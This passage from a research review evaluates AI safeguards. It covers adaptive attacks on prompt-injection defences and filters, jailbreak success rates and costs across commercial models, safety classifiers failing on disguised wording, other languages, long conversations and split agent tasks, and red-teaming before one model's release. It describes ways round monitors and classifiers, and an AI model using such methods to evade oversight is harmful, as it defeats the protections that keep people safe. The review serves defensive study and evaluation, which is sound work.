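| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
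| Training on attacks | Circuit breakers | 3.8–9.8% | 100% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | near 0% | bypassed in every case |

The earlier figures for circuit breakers are Zou and colleagues' averages for two models. Nasr and colleagues also used HarmBench requests, so the difference comes mainly from the attacks. Circuit breakers are the only parametric control from the previous sections that their study covers, and it provides no direct evidence about steering vectors or decoding controls.

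Keeping a defense's design secret can add little protection. Automated search got past MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design, which its developers had published.

Of the four families, the filters are most like the safety classifiers described earlier. Automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time. PIGuard resisted best, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time. In these tests the attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Most commercial products don't reveal this score, so an outsider might succeed less often. But people in the competition had only limited feedback and still found 123 successful attacks under the strictest setting.

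Many of the successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a filter with a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they are easy to add and they block less sophisticated attackers.

On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant did better than the program. The crowd's result is still more relevant to a developer, because a public chatbot faces everyone who wants to attack it, and attackers can share what works.

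The study's main limitation is that its 12 defences don't include the full set of safeguards around any leading commercial model, and three of its four filters are small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Anthropic's current system is much harder to get past. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting static tests, but weaker evidence that every overlay would fail as badly.

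*aiXamine* (2026) scored some commercial models on both kinds of test. A higher score means that the model resisted more of the attacks.

| Model | Fixed set of jailbreaks | Automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

The four models score within five points of each other on the fixed set, but up to 76 points apart on the adaptive attack. Someone choosing a model by its fixed-set score would have seen almost no difference between Claude and Grok. Claude's small drop also shows that adaptive attacks don't always succeed, although this was a general-purpose attack, not one designed for Claude's safeguards.

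### Why repeated tries matter

Even a small chance of success adds up over many tries, as the earlier example of 50 attempts at 4% showed. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so the defence would probably fail against someone who spent an afternoon trying.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides some real rates. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break AI models. In a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, among 24 models. Here is what those rates would mean if attempts were independent:

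| Success rate per try | At least one success in 20 tries | In 200 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Gray Swan's totals show that real attempts are far from independent. Its tracker lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, anyone who tried 100 times would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Some of the others probably gave up early, but those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each. This suggests that skill varies a lot and that people reuse a technique once they find one that works.

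The calculation therefore overstates the danger from unskilled attackers and understates it from skilled ones. It also leaves out what the provider does in the meantime. Suppose that each try has a 1% chance of success and each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%, however many tries the attacker had planned. An attacker who kept opening new accounts would need about six accounts on average to succeed. Account monitoring can therefore add a lot of protection to a filter that is far from perfect, if bans are hard to evade.

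Getting past an overlay once may also be of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues argued that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so the testers discussed below look for universal jailbreaks.

### Does it matter how much an attack costs?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregard how much computation an attack takes. They argue that if a cluster of GPUs can break a defence in 24 hours, the defence isn't secure in the way cryptography is. That is true, but a safeguard against misuse can be useful without being that secure. If breaking it takes a specialist several hours instead of taking a beginner ten minutes, fewer people can do it, and the provider has more time to notice them.

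The best-known evidence for this view comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

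The same report says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it got this way were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

The 40-fold figure compares only two models in one of the most heavily defended domains. It also depends on the testers already knowing about the public weakness. If they hadn't, the first model might have taken hours too, and the increase would look much smaller. But Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, says that the testers' own methods become more sophisticated each time the defences improve. The testers who needed seven hours were therefore probably better equipped than those who needed ten minutes, which would make the real improvement larger. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", which seems right.

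The institute attributes the improvement to the effort companies put into their safeguards. Across the models in one public competition, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. So we shouldn't expect models to become hard to jailbreak just because they become more capable. The institute suggests that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that its monitor can't.

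Expert time may also become a worse measure of how hard an overlay is to break. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who has such software can replace much of the expert's time with computing power. How much easier this makes an attack depends on how many queries the software needs and whether the provider notices them.

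A more basic problem with relying on the effort a jailbreak takes is that only the first attacker has to make that effort. An expert can spend a week on a universal jailbreak and then post it online, where a novice can copy it in a minute. Jailbreaking stays hard only if the provider finds and fixes the jailbreak quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. In the DeepSeek case, nobody fixed a known jailbreak.

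### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI has tried to estimate what attacks cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' models in the summer of 2026 to compare them. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which they tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

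FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. Those that passed both rounds were tested on all 72. FAR.AI counts a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of these.

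| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Having an expert choose the combinations made a big difference for the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert's attacks did best in the domains where random search also did well. This suggests that low-effort random testing is a good way for a developer to find where its safeguards are weakest.

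The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the true share is below about 0.3%, which FAR.AI converts into a minimum search cost. This limit depends more on how much FAR.AI tested than on how strong the safeguards are. The real cost could be far higher, or there could be no universal jailbreak of this kind.

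Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find one jailbreak in a given domain. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests only the promising combinations further.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
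| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay about five to eleven times as much in the domains where Grok and Gemini broke. The cost also depends on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simple average to get $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 and calls this the model's weakest domain. In the table above, the same domain is the most expensive of the four where Grok broke. The models ranked the same however FAR.AI calculated the cost, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular dollar figure.

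Part of the difference comes from a correction for near-duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks that are all variations on one idea expose fewer weaknesses than ten unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues calculate an effective number of jailbreaks:

N = (Σ w_u)² / Σ w_u w_v ρ_uv

Here w_u is the chance that jailbreak u passes both rounds of the attacker's testing. The overlap ρ_uv is the share of building blocks that jailbreaks u and v have in common, ignoring those that every candidate contains. The sum in the denominator runs over all pairs, including each jailbreak paired with itself. For ten jailbreaks with a weight of 1 each, N = 100/10 = 10 if they have nothing in common. If every two of them share half their building blocks, N = 100/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 5.5.

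This correction is debatable as a measure of the effort an attack takes, because someone who picks combinations at random finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones resemble each other. It is more useful as a guide to how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix.

The dollar figures cover only the price of using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took skilled people time to build. The count of jailbreaks is probably too low, because the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks in a human-checked sample but counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The graders didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models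 become more capable.

The biggest limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Its leaderboard is therefore a static test, though a large and well-designed one, and has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticise. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work well against the most robust models, and its announcement describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The omission matters little for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed anyway, but a lot for the two models that passed.

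### What became harder to break, and where

The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models show how much those omitted attacks can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

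According to the security company Penligent, the universal cyber jailbreaks the institute later found in GPT-5.6 also worked in long tasks with tools and didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI sent its prompts in ordinary chats without tools, so it wouldn't have seen failures that appear only in longer tasks. Safeguards that take experts a few hours to break are not much protection against a criminal group or a government, even considering that the institute had an inside view of them.

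The case that safeguards make jailbreaking harder is strongest for biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models FAR.AI tested, including the two that were easy to jailbreak in other domains. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found ten in Grok 4.3 but none in the newer Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, in the other four domains, so its developer probably added protection specifically for biology. Davies describes a similar gap within one model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

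These gaps probably exist because companies have put more work into biology and because dangerous cybersecurity requests are harder to tell from ordinary work. More investment in cybersecurity could reduce the first problem, but not the second without blocking more legitimate work.

Protection against biological misuse varies between models, however. On Gray Swan's benchmarks, the chance that one attempt gets harmful help with biological weapons is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. The rates for chemical weapons are lower, at 1.4% and 5.7%. A single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's. But they do show that some attempts still succeed against newer models in the domain where companies have worked hardest.

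The defences that have become hard to break have several layers and a company that keeps repairing them. FAR.AI credits the results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on such layers. Others have since reported jailbreaks of Fable 5, but those reports are disputed. In Anthropic's own tests of Constitutional Classifiers, bounty participants also found the newer designs harder to break than the original. By contrast, the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly single mechanisms that their developers had published and left unchanged. Nobody has published results from an equally broad set of adaptive attacks on the strongest commercial systems, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to the layers and how much to weaker testing.

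Some sceptics have become more optimistic. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, has worked on this problem for a decade. He was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI to cause as much harm as possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The evidence supports limited optimism, because a company can make universal jailbreaks much harder to develop in a narrow domain if it keeps investing, but it doesn't support relying on an overlay to stop a skilled team with time and money.

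A defence protects the public only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, or download a model with public weights and remove its safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable model therefore mainly delay misuse until a less protected model can do the same things. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare.

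## Do test results carry over to situations that were not tested?

A safety classifier can fail even when nobody is trying to get past it. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on short English questions about weapons and hacking, and a bank then uses it to screen conversations in Hindi with an agent that can move money. These conversations have little in common with the test questions, so the classifier could miss real harm, flag ordinary business, or both.

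Real use can differ from a test in wording, language, conversation length, and the tools that agents use, and it can involve harms that don't fit the classifier's categories. Researchers mostly study these differences with harmful prompts, so this problem overlaps with deliberate attack. In most of their tests, though, nobody tailors the prompts to the classifier, so a failure is better evidence of what the classifier learned than of an attacker's skill.

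### Ten classifiers on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly downloadable safety classifiers on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Over half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary research or business.

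Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The other classifiers also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 46 percentage points.

Part of this drop comes from how Young measured it. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A classifier that approved everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of more than 30 points caused only by the different mix of prompts. Comparing the share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught is fairer. Young's tables don't give this share separately for public and new prompts, but we can estimate it by assuming that each classifier handled the ten harmless new prompts about as well as the other harmless ones.

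| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) | Harmless prompts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 97.3% |
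| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% | 65.7% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the drop shrinks from 26 points to about three, and the model let most harmful prompts through in both sets. For the three best classifiers, however, the drop is real and about as large as Young reported. The new set is small, but its margin of error of about eight points is far too little to explain a fall from 91% to 30%.

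Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B could be a better choice than Qwen3Guard against new attacks, because its accuracy fell least. This seems to put too much weight on the drop in accuracy, since a classifier that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got a third of the harmless ones wrong, partly because it often gave no usable verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier did this in 13.6% of its responses, sometimes writing the harmful content it was supposed to block.

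The instructions a developer gives a classifier can also change its results. Young tried seven instruction templates on five of the classifiers. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but that of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A developer who uses a different template from the one in a published test may therefore get quite different accuracy.

### Did the benchmark prompts leak into training?

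Young's preferred explanation for the gap is that the classifiers may have seen the public prompts, or very similar ones, during training. This is called benchmark contamination, and it is plausible because the prompts were available online. But Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it, and the new prompts may have been harder.

The results on the public prompts give some support to the second explanation. The average miss rate across all ten classifiers was between 8% and 24%, depending on the category, for JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose prompts ask for harmful things openly. It was about 45% for two other public collections, which consist of jailbreaks. So prompts that had been online for years could still be hard for classifiers to catch if they disguised the request.

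The new prompts may also have been more ambiguous. One of Young's examples is a general question about protection against social engineering. A company's security trainer could easily ask it, so a classifier's decision to approve it may be reasonable given the information available. Annotators agreed closely on how to label the new prompts, but their agreement is weak evidence that the prompts were clear if they knew the prompts were meant to be attacks.

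*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Language models wrote new questions that break specific rules in AI regulations and official guidelines, then rewrote each harmful question as a professional or bureaucratic inquiry with the same aim. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of the plain questions but only 4% of the rewritten ones. Both versions were new, so leaked prompts can't easily explain the difference.

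This makes disguised wording the more likely explanation for most of Qwen3Guard's drop in Young's study, though leaks could still account for some of it. To find out how much, researchers would need to write new prompts as direct as the old ones and see whether the classifiers still do worse.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can also do badly on new prompts because it has learned the style of its training data. Developers usually combine many datasets, some containing only attacks and others only harmless text. If all the harmless examples in one dataset are business emails, a classifier can do well by learning that anything formatted like an email is safe.

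In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates test results. Fomin trained linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and evaluated them in two ways. The usual way holds back some prompts from every dataset. The stricter way holds back one whole dataset, trains on all the others, and repeats this for each dataset. Neither way trains a probe on the prompts used to test it, so leaked prompts can't explain the difference in results.

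Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. The probe therefore ranked the harmless prompt above the attack in 8.8% of pairs in the stricter test, 22 times the 0.4% in the usual test. In three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

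The failures affect harmless users too. One dataset consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other emails from this dataset, and about 17% when it didn't. A company that relied on the usual test results would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the filter flags harmless emails.

Another simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin also found that 28% of the most influential features in Llama's activations depended on particular datasets. However, removing those features hardly changed the result, and seven standard methods for improving generalisation didn't close the gap. The usual test therefore overstates performance, but we don't know exactly what the probes are getting wrong.

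Fomin's results also help explain Llama Guard's poor score in Young's study. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97% of direct harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks. Seven of every eight harmful prompts in Young's public set came from the jailbreak collections. A classifier's accuracy score can depend more on the mix of prompts in the test than on anything else.

### Other languages

The most encouraging evidence that results carry over comes from tests across languages, at least widely used ones. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall, the share of harmful items that a classifier catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

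*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for individual languages on PolyGuard, a benchmark that covers 17 languages. Qwen3Guard-8B, on its stricter setting, scored between 0.857 and 0.898 on prompts in the languages listed. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a classifier for models' answers, found similarly consistent scores for the European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, all within 0.044 of the English score. Scores were lower for Thai (0.739) and Hindi (0.642). The low Hindi score matters because the language has hundreds of millions of speakers.

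A classifier's strictness setting can affect its results as much as the language of the prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) compares classifiers on toxic prompts in many languages. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 35% of them on its loose setting and 83% on its strict one, which also flags content classed as controversial, while its precision fell only from 98% to 90%. Llama Guard 3 caught 29%. Some apparent failures in other languages may therefore reflect different definitions of harmful content, which a developer can partly fix by changing the setting.

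Some of PolyGuard's questions are translations, which may keep the assumptions of the originals. Zhao and colleagues built their questions in 13 language settings, including English, without translation, working from local rules and with local institutions in mind. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 0.85 on PolyGuard's questions, 0.61 on Zhao and colleagues' plain questions and 0.08 on their rewritten ones.

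This fall can't be attributed to language alone, because the questions also involve unfamiliar rules and more disguised wording. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets a developer supply the safety rule along with each question, scored 0.84 on the rewritten questions when given the relevant rule. It is also a larger model, but the result suggests that many failures came from lacking the relevant rule. The labels are also debatable, since native speakers agreed with them only 81.6% of the time.

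*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The common belief that models are always less safe in less widely used languages therefore needs qualification. The study measured refusals by the models themselves, so an overlay could behave differently. It also traced some of its most extreme results to bad translations, which could distort tests of classifiers in the same way.

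### Long conversations

Longer conversations give a model more chances to make a mistake and let a user approach a harmful request gradually. The evidence is mixed on how much this weakens safeguards.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) had an attacking model talk to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 for up to ten rounds. Each model faced each of five harmful objectives once, for 15 conversations in total. Four ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, the models tended to refuse more firmly as the rounds went on, which is the opposite of what we would expect if persistence gradually weakened their refusals.

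The study is too small to support firm conclusions. With four successes in 15 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Each conversation also stopped at the first success, so the later rounds include only conversations in which the model had already resisted, which alone would make those rounds look safer.

Some of the apparent resistance may be due to the attacker, which was also unreliable. Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a Llama model to write the attacks because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to do so. In early trials, the fine-tuned model stopped pursuing its objective after about 15 rounds and started thanking the other model for its insights. Shorter conversations and clearer instructions reduced this problem, but the attacker still refused three times, always against Gemini.

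The same three models also acted as judges, scoring each answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They agreed on all four jailbreaks but often disagreed about whether a refusal should get 1 or 2. That disagreement is harmless, but in several other rounds using a single judge's score would have changed the verdict, so Owiredu-Ashley used the median. Each model also scored its own answers, and there was too little data to tell whether this biased the scores.

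All three judges also saw only the latest answer, so taking the median of their scores can't correct for harm spread across several answers. If a model gave a harmful procedure over five answers, each too incomplete to score above 3, the study would record no jailbreak.

A later study, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion about persistence. It tested three models with public weights on two harmful objectives. The models nearly always gave safe answers on the first turn, but the share of safe answers fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The two studies used different models and attackers, so both could be right. Strong commercial models may resist persistence better than models with public weights, but 15 conversations aren't enough to establish that.

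Both studies measured the models' answers, not how well a separate classifier performed. The best evidence on classifiers comes from Google DeepMind. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about three times its rate for short requests, even though its training data included such conversations. A simpler probe missed 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Length by itself affected the selected probe much less, although it had not trained on very long prompts.

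### Safety as a property of the whole interaction

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that tests of single answers measure the wrong thing, because safety is a property of the whole interaction. A series of answers that are each acceptable can still have an unacceptable result. For example, a tutor may drift into explanations that the student can't follow, or a support chatbot may miss warning signs that build up over several messages.

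They borrow a description from robotics:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ_t)

Here s_t is the state of the interaction at step t, including the conversation so far. The action a_t is the model's next answer or tool call, and ξ_t stands for anything unpredictable, such as the user's reaction. The function f gives the next state. A developer defines a safe set of states and tries to ensure that an interaction starting in the set never leaves it. This property is called forward invariance.

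Suppose we could measure a user's distress from 0 to 10, and the safe set is everything up to 6. The user starts at 4, and each blunt answer raises distress by 1, so two are safe but a third brings it to 7. A filter that scores each answer separately would approve all three because they are equally blunt, while one that tracks the user's distress would stop the third.

Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that checks each planned answer against the developer's rules in the context of the conversation, and can block, rewrite or redirect it. They applied this to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming techniques in schools. They don't claim a guarantee, because nobody can measure a user's state exactly and social rules are hard to define. A robot might count as safe whenever it is at least a metre from a person, but there is no equally clear boundary for a conversation with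 a distressed teenager.

Their argument is convincing as a criticism of tests that use one message at a time. It also fits Anthropic's finding that a classifier does better when it is given the request and the answer together. Reading the whole conversation is also practical. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that summarises each turn and then looks for patterns across turns. On 14,038 conversations it reached an F1 score of 0.94, with half the false-positive rate of Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers work for the security company Zscaler and tested their own product-like system, so an outside test would be useful.

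### Agents

With agents, showing a classifier the whole task isn't enough. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) created 2,653 tasks for agents that use a computer. Each task divides a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate, about 12 on average. The researchers gave the task descriptions to Llama Guard 3 and three sizes of Qwen3Guard, starting with the first step and adding more.

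When shown only the first step, the classifiers flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks. The first step may contain nothing harmful, so this is not necessarily a mistake. But even when shown every step, the best classifier flagged only 27%. The classifiers were trained on chats, where the harm is usually in what someone asks or says, while the harm in these tasks comes from what the steps achieve together. Feng and colleagues included no harmless tasks, so we don't know how many false alarms a more sensitive classifier would raise.

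The agent framework, meaning the software around the model, also made a large difference. An agent built on the same Qwen model carried out 57.8% of the harmful tasks in one framework and 74.7% in another. A model's safety result in one framework may therefore not hold in another.

Classifiers designed for agents also have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. *OSGuard* (2026) tested DeAction, an existing guardrail for computer use. DeAction did well on ordinary task steps, and its unsafe labels were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to do the same job, caught 48%, and its unsafe labels were right 77% of the time. A general model with good instructions may therefore transfer better than a specialised guardrail, though Claude still missed about half of the unsafe actions.

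Fomin's probes show how unpredictable the transfer can be. One dataset consists of prompt injections hidden in the results of an agent's tools. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of them without having trained on that dataset, while a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B with the same training data detected none. Both probes had an AUC above 0.99 in the usual tests, so a developer could not have predicted this difference from those results.

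An agent can cause harm by leaving out something it should do, as well as by doing something it shouldn't. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models mainly check for forbidden actions. If an agent closed a customer's account as requested but never sent a legally required notice, a guard model would find nothing to flag, because each action the agent took would look acceptable. More training examples of forbidden actions wouldn't solve this, because the guard model needs information about the agent's duties.

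### Training on some attacks and testing on others

A developer can try to improve generalisation by training on one group of attacks and testing on another. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, did this for a small safety classifier, leaving some families of attacks out of the training. The success rate of attacks from the held-out families fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, so the defence carried over well to attacks it hadn't seen.

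Kanwat also set in advance how much accuracy the classifier could lose on ordinary prompts. This kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, requires evidence that the loss is smaller than the margin, so failing to find a loss is not enough. The measured AUC fell by at most 0.01, but the test was inconclusive because the data couldn't rule out a loss larger than the margin. Stating the margin made the reporting more honest, since many papers would have described the 0.01 drop as "no loss".

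The good result covered only families from one broad type of attack. Kanwat's automated search against the trained classifier succeeded on 47 of 50 requests. Kanwat also added part of the held-out test after seeing a first round of results.

### Which differences are best documented

The evidence that performance drops in untested situations is strongest for new wording and new data sources. Young, Fomin, and Zhao and colleagues all found large drops using different methods, and leaked prompts can't easily explain those found by Fomin and by Zhao and colleagues. The drops are at least as large for agents, but the agent benchmarks are newer and provide less information about false alarms. Results are good for languages with plentiful training data and clearly worse for Thai and Hindi. Studies of long conversations have conflicting results, and harms outside a classifier's categories have been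 measured least.

Nearly all of these results come from small classifiers with public weights, or from probes that researchers trained themselves. The companies with the most heavily used classifiers have more varied data from real traffic, which should help. But apart from Google DeepMind, they have published little about how their classifiers perform when the language, length or task changes, so outsiders can't check whether the extra variety helps.

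## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released behind a classifier layer?

Companies rarely publish much about how their classifiers perform outside their own tests. Claude Fable 5 is an exception because many of its problems were public. In its first three weeks, outsiders claimed to have broken its safeguards, the US government restricted who could use it, and Anthropic took it offline and retrained part of the classifier layer.

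### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same weights according to its *System Card* (2026) for the launch. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, behind four sets of classifiers covering cybersecurity; biology and chemistry; attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model; and work on developing frontier language models.

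What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. The API, which other companies build on, blocks the request by default and gives a reason, and developers have to opt in to the fallback. A company that overlooked this setting would get failed requests instead of weaker answers.

Fallback is useful as a safeguard only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants). Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. An attacker caught by the classifiers therefore loses most of the new model's advantage at this task, but can still use a fairly capable model.

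The classifiers don't always catch an attack at the start. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model up to 300 turns to exploit a flaw, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. An attacker could keep whatever the model had written by then. That output may not be very useful, since Anthropic reported at the launch that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations with the classifiers on, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those evaluations.

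### Tests before the release

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. To check this, it wrote a set of realistic hacking tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. Most of the testers below worked on these tasks.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
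|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some steps of longer tasks |
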